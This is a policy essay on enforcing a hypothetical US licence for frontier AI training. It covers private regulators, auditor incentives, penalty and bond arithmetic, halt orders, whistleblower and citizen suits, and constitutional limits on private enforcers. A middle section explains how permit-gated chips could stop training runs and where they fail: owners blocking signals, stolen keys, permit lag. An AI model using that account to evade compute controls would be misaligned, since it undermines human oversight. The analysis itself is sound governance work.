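In their scheme, the government licenses private regulators and requires every developer to buy the services of one. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, checks compliance and can collect fines. The government sets the results that private regulators must achieve, which might include at least a 95% chance of detecting a hidden training run of 10^26 FLOP. One private regulator might meet that target by re-running samples of a developer's work and another by reading the traffic between chips, and developers could pick whichever was cheaper or less disruptive. Competition should produce better methods than an agency would devise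 alone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on the idea and expresses the hope that small teams using AI agents will find new ways to govern the technology.

Developers who can choose their regulator might pick the most lenient one. An earlier version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), argues that private regulators would not compete on quality, because each would have to achieve the outcomes set by the government to keep its licence. This works if the government can measure those outcomes. It could stage a hidden training run to test whether a regulator detects it, but the risk of a rare disaster is much harder to measure. Suppose developers under a strict regulator have a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year and those under a lax one have a 1% chance. After five years the lax regulator would still have a 95%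 chance of a clean record, so the government would have almost no way to tell the two apart.

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models what would keep private regulators careful. Careful oversight costs a regulator 1 unit more than careless oversight. A careful regulator catches 60% of unsafe developers and a careless one catches none. Developers can see which kind of regulator they have before they decide whether to cut corners. The government has 1.2 units to spend on each regulator, through a bounty or a vigilance payment. A regulator receives the bounty only if it catches an unsafe developer. Every regulator receives the vigilance payment, but the government takes it back from any that misses an unsafe developer.

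| Developers' behaviour | Type of payment | Careful regulator's gain | Careless regulator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | Vigilance payment | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | Vigilance payment | 1.2 × 0.36 − 1 = −0.57 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a careful regulator deters developers from cutting corners, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty. Regulators therefore become careless, and developers cut corners again. Under the vigilance payment, a careful regulator keeps its money when developers behave, so being careful is profitable as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of care.

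In the last row of the table, developers cut corners whichever regulator oversees them. A careful regulator then keeps the payment only if it catches both competing developers, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and being careless pays better. Vigilance payments can therefore prevent a slide towards lax regulators only if developers fear detection.

Bova and colleagues then simulated regulators and developers who copy whoever is doing best. Regulators became careless under bounties, but many, though not all, stayed careful under vigilance payments. Once developers were used to behaving safely, a regulator could relax without immediately losing its payment, and unsafe development gradually returned. Larger payments kept more regulators careful but also slowed some developers whose work was safe enough to go ahead. Bova and colleagues think this delay matters less when an accident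 would mostly hurt outsiders, as it would with frontier AI.

The simulation had 50 regulators and 50 developers, many more than a licence for frontier training would involve, and it left out bribery and capture. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that if being first to market is valuable enough, a developer could outbid the government for a regulator's loyalty. The scheme also needs an agency that can find the breaches private regulators miss. In Gujarat, repeat measurements served this purpose. Auditors there also earned a bonus for accurate readings whether or not the plant was over the limit, which worked much like a vigilance payment.

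The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's suggestion that an agency assign highly rated evaluators in high-stakes cases. The ratings should depend on how well an evaluator's results hold up under a second check, because ratings based on the number of breaches found would act as a bounty.

### An arrangement for the invented licence

The agency could keep a register of accredited audit firms and appoint one by lot for each training run, after excluding any firm that advises the licence holder, owns shares in it or sells its products. This would rule out Accenture as Anthropic's auditor. The exclusions might leave too few firms. If five firms qualified and two had ties to the holder, drawing from the other three would still stop the holder from rewarding leniency, but the chosen firm might lack a skill the run required. Accrediting firms separately for counting computation, testing security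 and testing models would help, because small specialist firms could then join the register.

The agency pays the auditor a fixed fee from a levy on licence holders. Twenty people for six months, at $500,000 a year each, would cost $5 million, or about 1.2% of the $415 million chip rental for the run. An auditor on a fixed fee may do as little work as possible, so the agency holds back part of the fee until a second team has checked the results. If careless work saves the auditor $2 million and the check has a 91% chance of exposing it, the agency must hold back more than $2.2 million (2 ÷ 0.91). Developers might object that whoever controls the levy controls the auditors, and the PCAOB's shrinking budget supports that objection, so the statute should set the levy by a formula.

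Auditors need longer than one run to learn a developer's systems, so the same firm stays for up to three years before another replaces it. The outgoing firm's staff may not take jobs with the licence holder for two years afterwards. Rotation loses knowledge, and the new team will be weakest in its first few months. Overlapping the old and new teams for one run would reduce the loss, but it would cost more and let more people near the weights.

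For the repeat checks, the agency's own staff retest six of the 30 capability results and re-measure a sample of the computation. They choose the sample before the run and lodge a sealed list of it, so that nobody can change it later or prepare for it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposes a similar method for AI systems already in use and shows that one sealed sample can both test the system and score the auditor. The evidence is all from simulations, and deVadoss warns that the method fails if the inspected company gets to judge the results. Developers will object that a second team doubles the number of outsiders with access to their model. The second team should therefore work inside the data centre, under the same limits as the auditor.

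Finally, the auditor is liable if it skips any step on a published list, such as reading the purchase records or making an unannounced visit, but not for every harm the model causes. The statute states who can claim, so that victims don't have to spend a decade finding out, as the PIP patients did. Audit firms would want a cap on damages, because no insurer would cover an unlimited share of a catastrophe. A cap would leave most victims of a catastrophe without full compensation, but an audit firm could not pay them all in full anyway. Even a capped claim of several times the fee would make skipping a step unprofitable.

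## Powers and penalties that would deter a breach

If an auditor discovers a secret third data centre on day 60, a month of the training run remains. Somebody needs the power to stop the licence holder during that month, or to impose a penalty afterwards that leaves it worse off than if it had complied. An enforcer of the hypothetical licence would need seven powers in all.

| Power | Breach it answers |
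|---|---|
| Demanding records | Computation above the cap, and capability tests that the holder skipped or altered |
| Entering premises without notice | Training at an unlisted site, and weights left on a poorly protected server |
| Questioning staff | Incidents that the holder concealed, and safety objections that managers overruled |
| Ordering an interim halt | A failed capability test, or a security hole that thieves could use before any hearing |
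| Fining | Late incident reports, and overruns that inspectors discover after the run |
| Suspending the licence | Security or testing failures that the holder has not yet repaired |
| Revoking the licence | Deliberate or repeated breaches, and lying to inspectors |

The power to demand records has to extend to the holder's bank and cloud companies, since the secret third site may not appear in the holder's own files. The holder can agree in the licence to let inspectors into the two named sites, but the owner of that site may not have agreed to let them in. The US Supreme Court held in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if the owner turns them away, so a judge should be available to issue one within hours. Staff should be able to talk to inspectors without a manager in the room.

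### Making a breach unprofitable

A company that cares only about money will keep to a condition if

p × F ≥ G

where p is the chance that it gets caught and punished, F is the total penalty and G is its gain from the breach. The economist Gary Becker set out this reasoning in 1968.

Suppose a licence holder could earn an extra $2 billion in profit by secretly exceeding the compute cap to train a better model. If the law caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover, as the EU's AI Act does, a holder with a turnover of $40 billion would owe at most $1.2 billion. Even if detection were certain, the holder could pay the fine and keep $800 million, so better auditing cannot solve this problem. With a 68% chance of detection, the auditor's chance of finding false register entries in the earlier example, the penalty would have to be at least $2 billion ÷ 0.68, or about $2.9 billion, to cancel the expected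 gain.

A cap based on turnover is even weaker against a start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing yet. A bond would solve this, because its size can depend on the training run. Before the run, the licence holder would deposit, say, $3 billion with the agency, and would lose it if the agency proved a serious breach.

The agency could also make the holder delete the model, suspend its licence or take away its computing power. The table assumes that the holder must keep paying rent for idle chips and loses $500 million in profit for each month its next model is delayed.

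| Penalty | Total cost to the holder | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Fine alone | $1.2 billion | Impossible |
| Fine, and 90 days without the 96,000 chips (rent only) | $1.6 billion | Impossible |
| Fine, and deletion of the model | $3.2 billion | 63% |
| Fine, and six months' suspension | $4.2 billion | 48% |
| Fine, and loss of the bond | $4.2 billion | 48% |
| Fine, loss of the bond, and deletion | $6.2 billion | 32% |

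Deleting the model counts as a $2 billion penalty because the licence holder loses what it gained from the breach. Deletion works only if someone discovers the breach before the holder has made much money from the model or used it to train another.

Detection does not guarantee the full penalty, though. If the agency detects 68% of breaches but imposes the full penalty in only half of those cases, p is 34%. A fine and a suspension would then cost the holder $1.4 billion on average, so the breach would still be profitable. Only the combination in the last row would deter it, and only barely. An agency might well hesitate to suspend a large developer whose customers depend on it, but keeping the bond would be easier because the agency already holds it.

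Bonds are expensive. If the licence holder could earn 10% on its $3 billion elsewhere and the agency pays 4%, a year's deposit costs $180 million, or 43% of the chip rental for the run. An established company could afford this more easily than a newcomer. Accepting the company's own promise to pay would be cheaper but risky, as American coal mining shows. Federal law requires mining companies to guarantee the cost of restoring the land, and some states let the largest ones guarantee it themselves. Three of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of such promises outstanding. An AI bond should therefore be cash or a guarantee from an independent financial company.

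The penalty should also grow with the breach. If the holder lost the whole bond for going 1% over the cap, it would have no reason to stop at 1%. It could instead lose $500 million for every 10^25 FLOP over the cap, so that it would lose the whole bond at an overrun of 20%.

### Stopping a run before the hearing

Penalties can deter a holder from breaking a condition, but the enforcer needs the stop power to halt a dangerous model that is already in training. At $2 per chip-hour, halting 96,000 chips costs about $4.6 million a day in rental. Adding $10 million a day for profit lost to the delay brings the holder's total cost to about $14.6 million a day.

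Now suppose the model appears to have failed its test on biological weapons. If the result is right, each further day of training carries a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $100 million. If the result is wrong, a day's halt wastes $14.6 million. Halting is the better choice whenever the chance that the result is right exceeds 14.6 ÷ 114.6, or about 13%. The figures are invented, but they show why an enforcer should act on fairly weak evidence when the possible harm is very large. However, about seven out of eight halts ordered at the 13% threshold would be unjustified.

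If the licence holder always pays for a mistaken halt, it has a good reason to keep records that settle doubts quickly, but officials have little reason to be careful. If the enforcer always pays, it may never use its power to order a halt. An auditor on a $5 million contract could not survive paying for a two-day mistake costing $9.2 million in rent. American courts normally require a private party to deposit security before they grant it a temporary order against someone else, though the federal government is exempt. Security covering ten days' rent would be $46 million, more than most auditors or campaign groups could deposit.

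A compensation fund paid for by all licence holders seems the best compromise. The holder would bear the cost of the first two days of any halt as part of the cost of having a licence. After that, the fund would cover the chip rental if the halt turned out to be a mistake, unless the holder's poor records had caused the doubt that led to it. The fund would not cover lost profits, which are too easy to exaggerate.

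An AI inspector's order to halt training could take effect immediately, as some mine safety orders do. Under a 1977 federal act, an inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine must order the operator to withdraw its miners at once, and the operator can challenge the order afterwards. The AI inspector's order would expire after 48 hours unless a senior official confirmed it, and a tribunal with technical members would then have five days to decide the licence holder's appeal. If the tribunal met that deadline, the longest halt before a ruling would be a week, which would cost $32 million in rent, or about 8% of the total for the run. If it missed the deadline, training could resume in a dispute about counting FLOP, but not after a failed capability test.

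Disputes about the compute cap could also be handled more cheaply than by a halt. The holder could save a sealed snapshot of the weights on the day the dispute began and carry on training. If it lost, it would delete everything after the snapshot. This is safe enough when the only question is whether the run is too big, provided that inspectors can make sure no copy of the deleted weights survives. It isn't safe if thieves might reach the weights, or if the model has failed a capability test, because a model can do damage during training.

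### Chips that run only with a permit

A holder could ignore an order to stop. Several researchers have proposed chips that would stop anyway, because they would work only with a permit that expires. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes one design in detail. Each chip would contain thousands of tiny security circuits, and each circuit would work as follows:

1. It generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
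2. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is the permit, and nobody can use it twice because the next request will contain a different number.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls with each operation. When it reaches zero, the circuit stops doing a small job that the chip needs in order to function.

Refusing to renew the permit is enough to end a run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that a remote "stop" signal would be unreliable because the chip's owner could block it from reaching the chip. In some permit schemes, the chip would slow down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one in which it would fall to 1% of normal performance.

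For the invented licence, the agency could issue a permit at each checkpoint. Each permit would cover 5×10^25 FLOP, or about 5.2×10^20 for each of the 96,000 chips, which would last 15 days. If the model failed its test at the fourth checkpoint, the agency would not sign the next permit and the run would end. But if an emergency arose a day after a renewal, the chips could run for another 14 days. Shorter permits would reduce the delay, but Petrie recommends permits that last days, so that a broken network connection does not shut down legitimate work. With five-day permits, a run could still add nearly 1.7×10^25 FLOP after the agency decided to stop it. An inspector in the building, or a cloud company that cuts off the customer, could act much faster.

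The chips also can't detect most breaches. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) points out that hardware can enforce limits only on what it can measure, such as operations or running time. People would still have to decide whether a test result was dangerous.

Whoever holds the keys could stop a run by withholding permits. Petrie would keep the keys off the chips and require several independent parties to cooperate in using them, because a thief with the keys could issue unlimited permits. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently. With three key-holders, such as the agency, the auditor and a court-appointed trustee, the rules could require two signatures for each permit, so a run would stop only if two of them refused to sign. If all three had to sign, any one of them could stop the run.

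Official delay would also stop the chips if a permit was not renewed on time, whereas under OpenAI's plan for federal testing, a missed deadline lets the developer go ahead. A government shutdown or a staff shortage could therefore halt every licensed run in the country. Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting the key-holders' power with a baseline of uses that never need a permit, such as small clusters or approved models, which they describe as a kind of "bill of rights" for chip owners. The fear of abuse is greater between countries. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, warn that if one bloc designed the security processor in another's chips, it might use hidden flaws in the permit system to restrict those chips.

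None of this is ready. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (April 2024) estimated that a version using the chips' built-in software could be in use within 12 months at best, and a sturdier hardware version in two to four years. Two years later, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches as plausible ideas without working prototypes. He thinks simpler versions that build on existing chips' security features are closer, but he cites an estimate that full on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

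*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to such controls is adoption rather than technical feasibility, because leading AI nations have little reason to accept them. That is probably true of a treaty, but a domestic regulator could require permit chips in licensed data centres. Its main obstacle would be waiting for the chips to become available, and until then it can send inspectors. Petrie himself calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward way to govern computing power, but notes that powerful chips often end up in places with little oversight. Permit chips would therefore be most useful against stolen chips and secret sites.

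### Insurers and whistleblowers

Insurers could punish a careless licence holder by charging it more or refusing to cover it. If the licence required insurance, a refusal would stop the training run. American nuclear operators must carry $500 million of liability insurance for each site, and if an accident costs more, all of them contribute to a shared fund of about $16 billion. A similar fund would give AI developers a financial reason to care about one another's safety.

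Premiums alone would be a weak deterrent. Suppose a policy pays up to $1 billion after a disaster, and the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1% for a careful developer and 1% for a careless one. The expected payouts are at most $1 million and $10 million a year. Even an insurer that could tell the two developers apart would charge the careless one only about $9 million more, which is trivial compared with a $2 billion gain. Insurers also pay only for losses, so an overrun that hurt nobody would cost them nothing. The law should forbid insurance against fines, because otherwise developers could pay a premium instead of the penalty.

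Rewards for whistleblowers look more promising, because employees are often the only people who know about a breach. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, and in 2023 it awarded one person $279 million. Rewards at an AI company would have to be large too. If an engineer would lose $20 million in shares by being dismissed, and thinks a report has an even chance of leading to a fine, she would need a reward of at least $40 million to break even. That is 3.3% of a $1.2 billion fine. If the maximum fine were $1 million, as it is for a first violation of the American state laws, a 30% share would be only $300,000.

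Paying informants a share of the fine gives them a reason to wait while the overrun grows, because a larger overrun brings a larger fine. A better scheme would pay the largest share to whoever reports first, and reduce it for each day the informant knew about the breach and didn't report it.

A licensing statute should also protect any informant who honestly reports a suspected breach, whether or not it involves fraud. In September 2020 Ventavia, a company running trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, hired Brook Jackson as a regional director. She complained to her managers about breaches of the trial rules, and Ventavia dismissed her about two weeks after she started, on the day she contacted the Food and Drug Administration. In November 2026 a federal appeal court rejected her retaliation claim under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. Sheppard's *Fifth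 Circuit* (2026) explains that the court found the timing "suspicious", but that she had not plausibly linked her complaints to fraud against the government. An engineer who was dismissed for reporting a false capability test could lose a retaliation claim for the same reason.

### Suing on the government's behalf

The False Claims Act also lets a private person, called a relator, sue in the government's name and keep up to 30% of the money recovered, as Judge Branch (2026) describes in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*. A company that has defrauded the government owes three times the loss, plus a penalty for each violation. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days while the government decides whether to take over the case. If it declines, the relator can go ahead alone.

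In the 2024 financial year, these suits produced about $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion in settlements and judgments under the act. The law firm Saul Ewing (2026) gives a more recent figure of over $330 million for relators' share of recoveries.

The False Claims Act would rarely apply to a licence breach, because the government loses no money when a developer trains too large a model. It might apply if the developer sold the model to a federal agency and falsely certified that it had complied with its licence. For other breaches, Congress would have to write a similar private right to sue into the licensing statute, and opponents are challenging that kind of right in court.

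They argue that only the president and his officers may enforce the law for the United States. In 2024 a Florida judge agreed and dismissed a doctor's suit alleging Medicare fraud, on the ground that relators are federal officers who haven't been properly appointed. An appeal court reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. Judge Branch reasoned that a relator doesn't hold a continuing position, since the role lasts for one case, brings at most one payment and belongs to one person. The court sent two other objections back to the Florida judge: that relators use executive power that the Constitution gives to the president alone, and that the president has too little control over them.

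Four other federal appeal courts have upheld the suits, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A fifth is considering a similar challenge in a case about the marketing of HIV drugs, argued in March 2026 (Dinsmore, *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*). According to the law firm Seyfarth, at least three Supreme Court justices think the court should take up the question. The right to sue is therefore safe for now in most of the country, but making a licensing system depend on it would be risky.

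Jackson's case shows how much control the government keeps. She had also sued as a relator over the vaccine trials. The government at first let her proceed, then stepped in to end the case, arguing that it was weak, conflicted with public health policy and would burden federal agencies. Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, upheld the dismissal over Jackson's objection. According to *Suing the Government in the Government's Name* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site, Willett also doubted in a separate opinion whether Congress can let private citizens bring such cases at all.

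The best reason to allow private suits is that a future administration might stop enforcing AI licences, as happened with consumer finance rules in 2025. But an administration that wanted to protect a developer could also have the suits dismissed. If Congress took that power away, the suits would be more useful but easier to challenge as an intrusion on the president's authority.

### Citizen suits and what outsiders can know

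Under the US Clean Water Act of 1972, people affected by pollution can sue a company for breaching its discharge permit. They must first give the company and the authorities 60 days' notice, and they cannot sue if the government is already pursuing the case diligently. Any penalty goes to the Treasury, but if they win, a court can order the company to pay their legal costs.

Friends of the Earth sued Laidlaw, which ran a waste incinerator in South Carolina. The judge found that Laidlaw had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times and saved about $1.1 million by doing so, but imposed a penalty of only $405,800. He thought the penalty and legal costs together would deter future breaches. Larger cases can take much longer. Environmental groups sued ExxonMobil in 2010 over air pollution from its complex in Baytown, Texas, and an appeal court upheld a $14.25 million penalty only in December 2024.

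If claimants had to give 60 days' notice, as under the Clean Water Act, a campaign group that learned of a breach on day 30 of a 90-day training run could not sue until day 90. The Supreme Court has also ruled that citizens cannot sue under the Act over violations that are wholly in the past, so adopting the same rule here would defeat the claim as soon as the run ended.

Campaigners would also need standing, which means showing a court that the breach harms them in particular. Laidlaw's neighbours had standing because they had stopped fishing and swimming in the river. Someone who merely fears that a badly protected model might be stolen would probably not have standing. Relators avoid this difficulty because the government in effect assigns them part of its own claim.

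Citizen suits work mainly because permit holders must measure their own discharges and file the results in public reports. A campaign group can often prove its case from the polluter's own figures. There is no comparable source of information about training runs. Neighbours can see that a data centre is drawing power, but not whether it is training a model or serving customers, let alone whether somebody skipped a test. A court can order a company to hand over documents, but usually only after the plaintiff has made a plausible case without them. Jackson could describe problems at Ventavia because she had worked there.

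A licence could narrow this gap by making the holder publish its FLOP total each month, along with the auditor's findings. Outsiders might then be able to sue over a breach of the compute cap or a missed test. This approach doesn't suit security conditions, because publishing the weaknesses in a holder's defences would help thieves.

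## What powers the law lets a private body hold

If a legislature gave a private body all seven enforcement powers, a court would probably strike some of them down, at least in the United States. Judges have distrusted private enforcers for more than 400 years, especially those that profit from the cases they bring. Modern courts mostly ask whether a public authority has the final say over what the private body does.

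### Two English precedents

In 1557 Queen Mary granted a charter to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. Its officers could search printers' premises and seize books printed unlawfully. The Crown wanted to suppress heresy and sedition, and the guild knew who owned and used the presses. In return, its members got a near-monopoly on English printing. They also held exclusive rights to particular titles, so a search for forbidden books could turn up pirated copies of their own. In 1695 the House of Commons refused to renew the licensing law behind this system, and its stated reasons included the Company's monopoly and the searches of private houses.

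The College of Physicians policed London's doctors in a similar way. It refused to license Thomas Bonham, who had a medical degree from Cambridge, and its officers, called censors, fined him and later had him jailed for practising anyway. By statute, an unlicensed doctor owed £5 for each month of practice, and the College kept half. Bonham sued for false imprisonment and won in 1610. Sir Edward Coke, the chief justice, reasoned that the censors could not summon a man, sentence him and then take a share of his fine. Coke also suggested that judges could override an Act of Parliament that made someone a judge in their own case. English courts later dropped that idea but kept the rule against judging your own case.

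An industry body for AI could easily repeat both mistakes. If it kept the fines it imposed, it would be in the College's position, and if its inspectors came from rival developers, they could learn a competitor's training methods while searching for hidden chips. The fines should therefore go to the treasury, and the inspectors should not work for anyone in the industry.

### Who has the last word on a rule

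In the US, the private nondelegation doctrine limits the government power that private regulators can be given. The Constitution does not mention private regulators. Judges developed the doctrine, and two cases about coal still define it.

A federal law of 1935 let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal, together with representatives of more than half the miners, set maximum working hours for every mine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck this down, objecting that it let some companies regulate others whose interests might conflict with theirs. Congress then let boards of coal producers propose minimum prices, which a public commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's authority.

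The law that survived in 1940 let producers draft rules but not make the final decision. A law that let two-thirds of frontier developers vote to require six weeks of testing from everyone would resemble the one that failed in 1936. It would be closer to the 1940 law if developers could only propose the six weeks to an agency that was free to choose four or eight.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court found it lawful for a private company to prepare the financial projections behind a federal charge. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) levies the charge on telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet services. Duncan (2026) summarises the Court's reasons in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, a federal appeal ruling on horse racing. The company makes no policy and is, in the Court's words, "just doing arithmetic". The FCC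 appoints its board and approves its budget, and the company must follow the FCC's directions. The FCC can also review all of the company's work afresh, and the projections have no effect until the FCC has had a chance to revise them.

Letting a private auditor count a training run's FLOP and send the total to an agency looks legally safe, because it is close to work the law already lets private bodies do. Deciding whether a half-trained model is too dangerous to keep training is quite different work, so the same reasoning doesn't cover it.

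### Penalties, searches and racehorses

In 2023 FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organisation, began an expedited proceeding to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could review the decision. In November 2024 the federal appeal court in Washington held that Alpine would probably win its nondelegation claim on this point. The court let the proceeding continue but barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had the chance to review the case. By the same reasoning, if losing a training licence would put the holder out of business, an AI industry body could not cancel it before a public agency had the chance to review the decision.

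Horse racing has tested the doctrine much further. In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them it could not question the authority's judgment. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the rule-making system in 2022. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to cancel, add to or change the authority's rules, and all three appeal courts that have considered the amended rule-making system have upheld it.

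They disagree about enforcement. The authority and its anti-doping contractor can investigate, demand documents, search premises, impose fines and suspensions, and seek an injunction in court. The FTC's main role comes after a punishment, when the person punished can ask an administrative judge for a fresh review and then petition the FTC itself. One veterinarian forgot two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The authority's investigators found them two weeks after the ban began, and he received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month suspension. The administrative judge agreed, and the FTC declined to hear his appeal.

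The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that this arrangement was unconstitutional. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the court to think again in light of *Consumers' Research*, and it sent similar cases back to two other appeal courts. They have not converged since:

- **The Sixth Circuit**, which covers Kentucky, upheld the law again in December 2025. Its chief judge, Jeffrey Sutton, found that the authority lacks the final say over rules and enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025).
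- **The Fifth Circuit** struck down the enforcement powers again in June 2026, in Judge Duncan's opinion.
- **The Eighth Circuit**, which had upheld the law in 2024, had yet to rule again by July 2026, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026).

The Sixth Circuit relied heavily on the FTC's power to write rules for the authority. The FTC could forbid excessive searches, or require the authority to get permission before suing anyone. The challengers were attacking the law as a whole, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully. They failed because the FTC could adopt such rules.

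Duncan replies that the FTC cannot use a rule to rewrite a division of powers that Congress set by statute. He also thinks review at the end comes too late. By then the authority has investigated, searched and charged the owner, and the penalty takes effect at once unless it is suspended. An owner who settles may never reach the FTC. He compares the scheme to a city that lets a car club stop speeding drivers and issue tickets, with the police reviewing the fines later, and says anyone would conclude that the club was enforcing the speed limit.

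The Sixth Circuit has a reasonable case on the narrow question of whether the whole law must be struck down. But the Fifth Circuit seems right about timing, which would matter even more for AI because a later appeal cannot undo a search that has already exposed a developer's methods.

The law remains in force in most of the country because the Fifth Circuit has put its own ruling on hold. Thornton (2026) reports in *Anti-HISA Lawsuit By Three States Asks For Yet Another Go* that Oklahoma, West Virginia and Louisiana have asked the Supreme Court to review their defeat in the Sixth Circuit. The authority responded to their petition on 28 August, and the conflict remains unresolved.

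### Drafting for the strictest court

Congress need not wait for the answer, because it could write an AI statute that satisfies both courts. A developer with a data centre in Texas could probably bring its challenge in the Fifth Circuit anyway, so that court's standard is the one to meet. Taken together, the rulings suggest five requirements:

1. The public agency approves each rule before it binds anyone.
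2. The agency can reject or rewrite a rule simply because it disagrees with the policy.
3. The agency can reconsider any penalty from scratch, including the facts.
4. A penalty that could destroy a company waits until the agency has had the chance to review it.
5. The agency can approve, stop or change the private body's investigations, searches and lawsuits while they are under way.

Only the Fifth Circuit requires the last of these. The statute itself should include all five, because the Fifth Circuit will not assume that an agency can add them later.

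Thomas published his July plan after the Fifth Circuit's ruling, and it meets most of the listed requirements. The supervisor would approve every rule, hear appeals and be able to enforce the rules directly. Thomas recognises that giving the SRO exclusive power to enforce would raise nondelegation problems. He would limit the supervisor's edits to subjects within the SRO's remit, which is probably safe if the limits are broad. Texas argued that the FTC's power to change racing rules was too narrow, and lost because the statute lets the FTC act for any of the law's purposes.

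His plan to let only the board remove its own members is riskier. The racing authority has the same arrangement, and the Fifth Circuit counted it as a sign of weak supervision, contrasting it with the SEC's power to remove FINRA's directors for cause and even end FINRA's role as a regulator. The court expressed no opinion on whether FINRA itself is lawful. The plan would be closer to the FINRA model, and the board would lose little independence, if the supervisor could remove a governor for proven misconduct but not for a disagreement over policy.

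In racing, this much supervision might defeat the purpose of using a private body, which was supposed to be faster than an agency. The authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026, roughly 16 a week since its first programme began in July 2022, and the FTC could hardly examine each one in advance. But if each of a dozen AI developers gave rise to 20 searches, document demands and penalties a year, an AI agency would have 240 decisions to make, or fewer than five a week. A duty officer could approve the urgent ones by telephone. The agency would still need people who understood what they were approving, so private inspectors would reduce its need for expert staff by less than their supporters hope.

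### Officers, judges and juries

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, objects to an AI self-regulatory organisation even under public supervision. He writes on behalf of the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, and relies on the Appointments Clause. That clause requires the president, a court or a department head to appoint officers of the United States, with the Senate's consent for the most senior. FINRA's staff examine brokers and enforce federal law without any such appointment. Morgan argues that "the presidency can't be privatized", so FINRA is unconstitutional and an AI version would be too.

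His conclusion goes further than current law. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument, although it sided against the racing authority on almost every other question about its enforcement. The court relied on a 1995 Supreme Court decision about Amtrak, the railway company. Under that decision, a corporation is part of the government if the government created it by special law, for public purposes, and keeps permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The government does not appoint the racing authority's directors, so the clause did not apply to them.

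The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* attacks that reasoning. It argues that the test should be whether the directors hold significant federal power in a continuing position, since otherwise Congress could escape any constitutional limit by setting up a company. The objection is serious, and the Supreme Court may one day accept it. In the meantime, someone designing an AI body would also have to decide how much of the board the government appoints. If it appoints most of the board, the body looks more like a public agency whose members need proper appointments, but if it appoints none, the body looks less subordinate.

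The best reply to Morgan is to give the private body less power. If its staff only gather evidence and recommend penalties, and a properly appointed official makes every binding decision, unappointed people hold little federal power. Thomas's plan doesn't go that far, because his SRO would impose lighter sanctions itself. The plan could be changed so that an official must sign each sanction and has a real opportunity to refuse.

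The people who judge a case must also have no stake in it. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), a lower court had barred Alabama's optometry board from hearing charges against optometrists who worked for a chain of shops. Every board member was in private practice and might have gained customers if the chain's optometrists lost their licences. The Supreme Court agreed that this possible financial interest disqualified the members, though it sent the case back for the lower court to consider a new state ruling. A panel of AI executives deciding whether to suspend a competitor's training run would have the same conflict. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar complaint about the horse racing authority because the challengers had not shown that its directors had financial interests in regulating competitors. Competitors can therefore advise on what a technical rule means, but they should not vote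 on whether a developer broke it.

A person facing a fine may also be entitled to a jury trial. The SEC fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury trial because the fine was meant to punish him and the charge closely resembled common-law fraud. The Court did not overrule *Atlas Roofing* (1977), which had allowed an agency to fine employers without a jury trial for breaching workplace safety rules that had no common-law equivalent.

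Exceeding a compute cap looks more like breaching a safety rule, while falsifying test results looks like fraud, so one set of facts could lead to two kinds of hearing. Keeping a developer's $3 billion bond as a punishment would probably raise the same jury question as a fine. Suspending a licence should not, since *Jarkesy* concerned money penalties. The agency could therefore suspend a licence quickly and seek any large fine in federal court, where the holder could ask for a jury.

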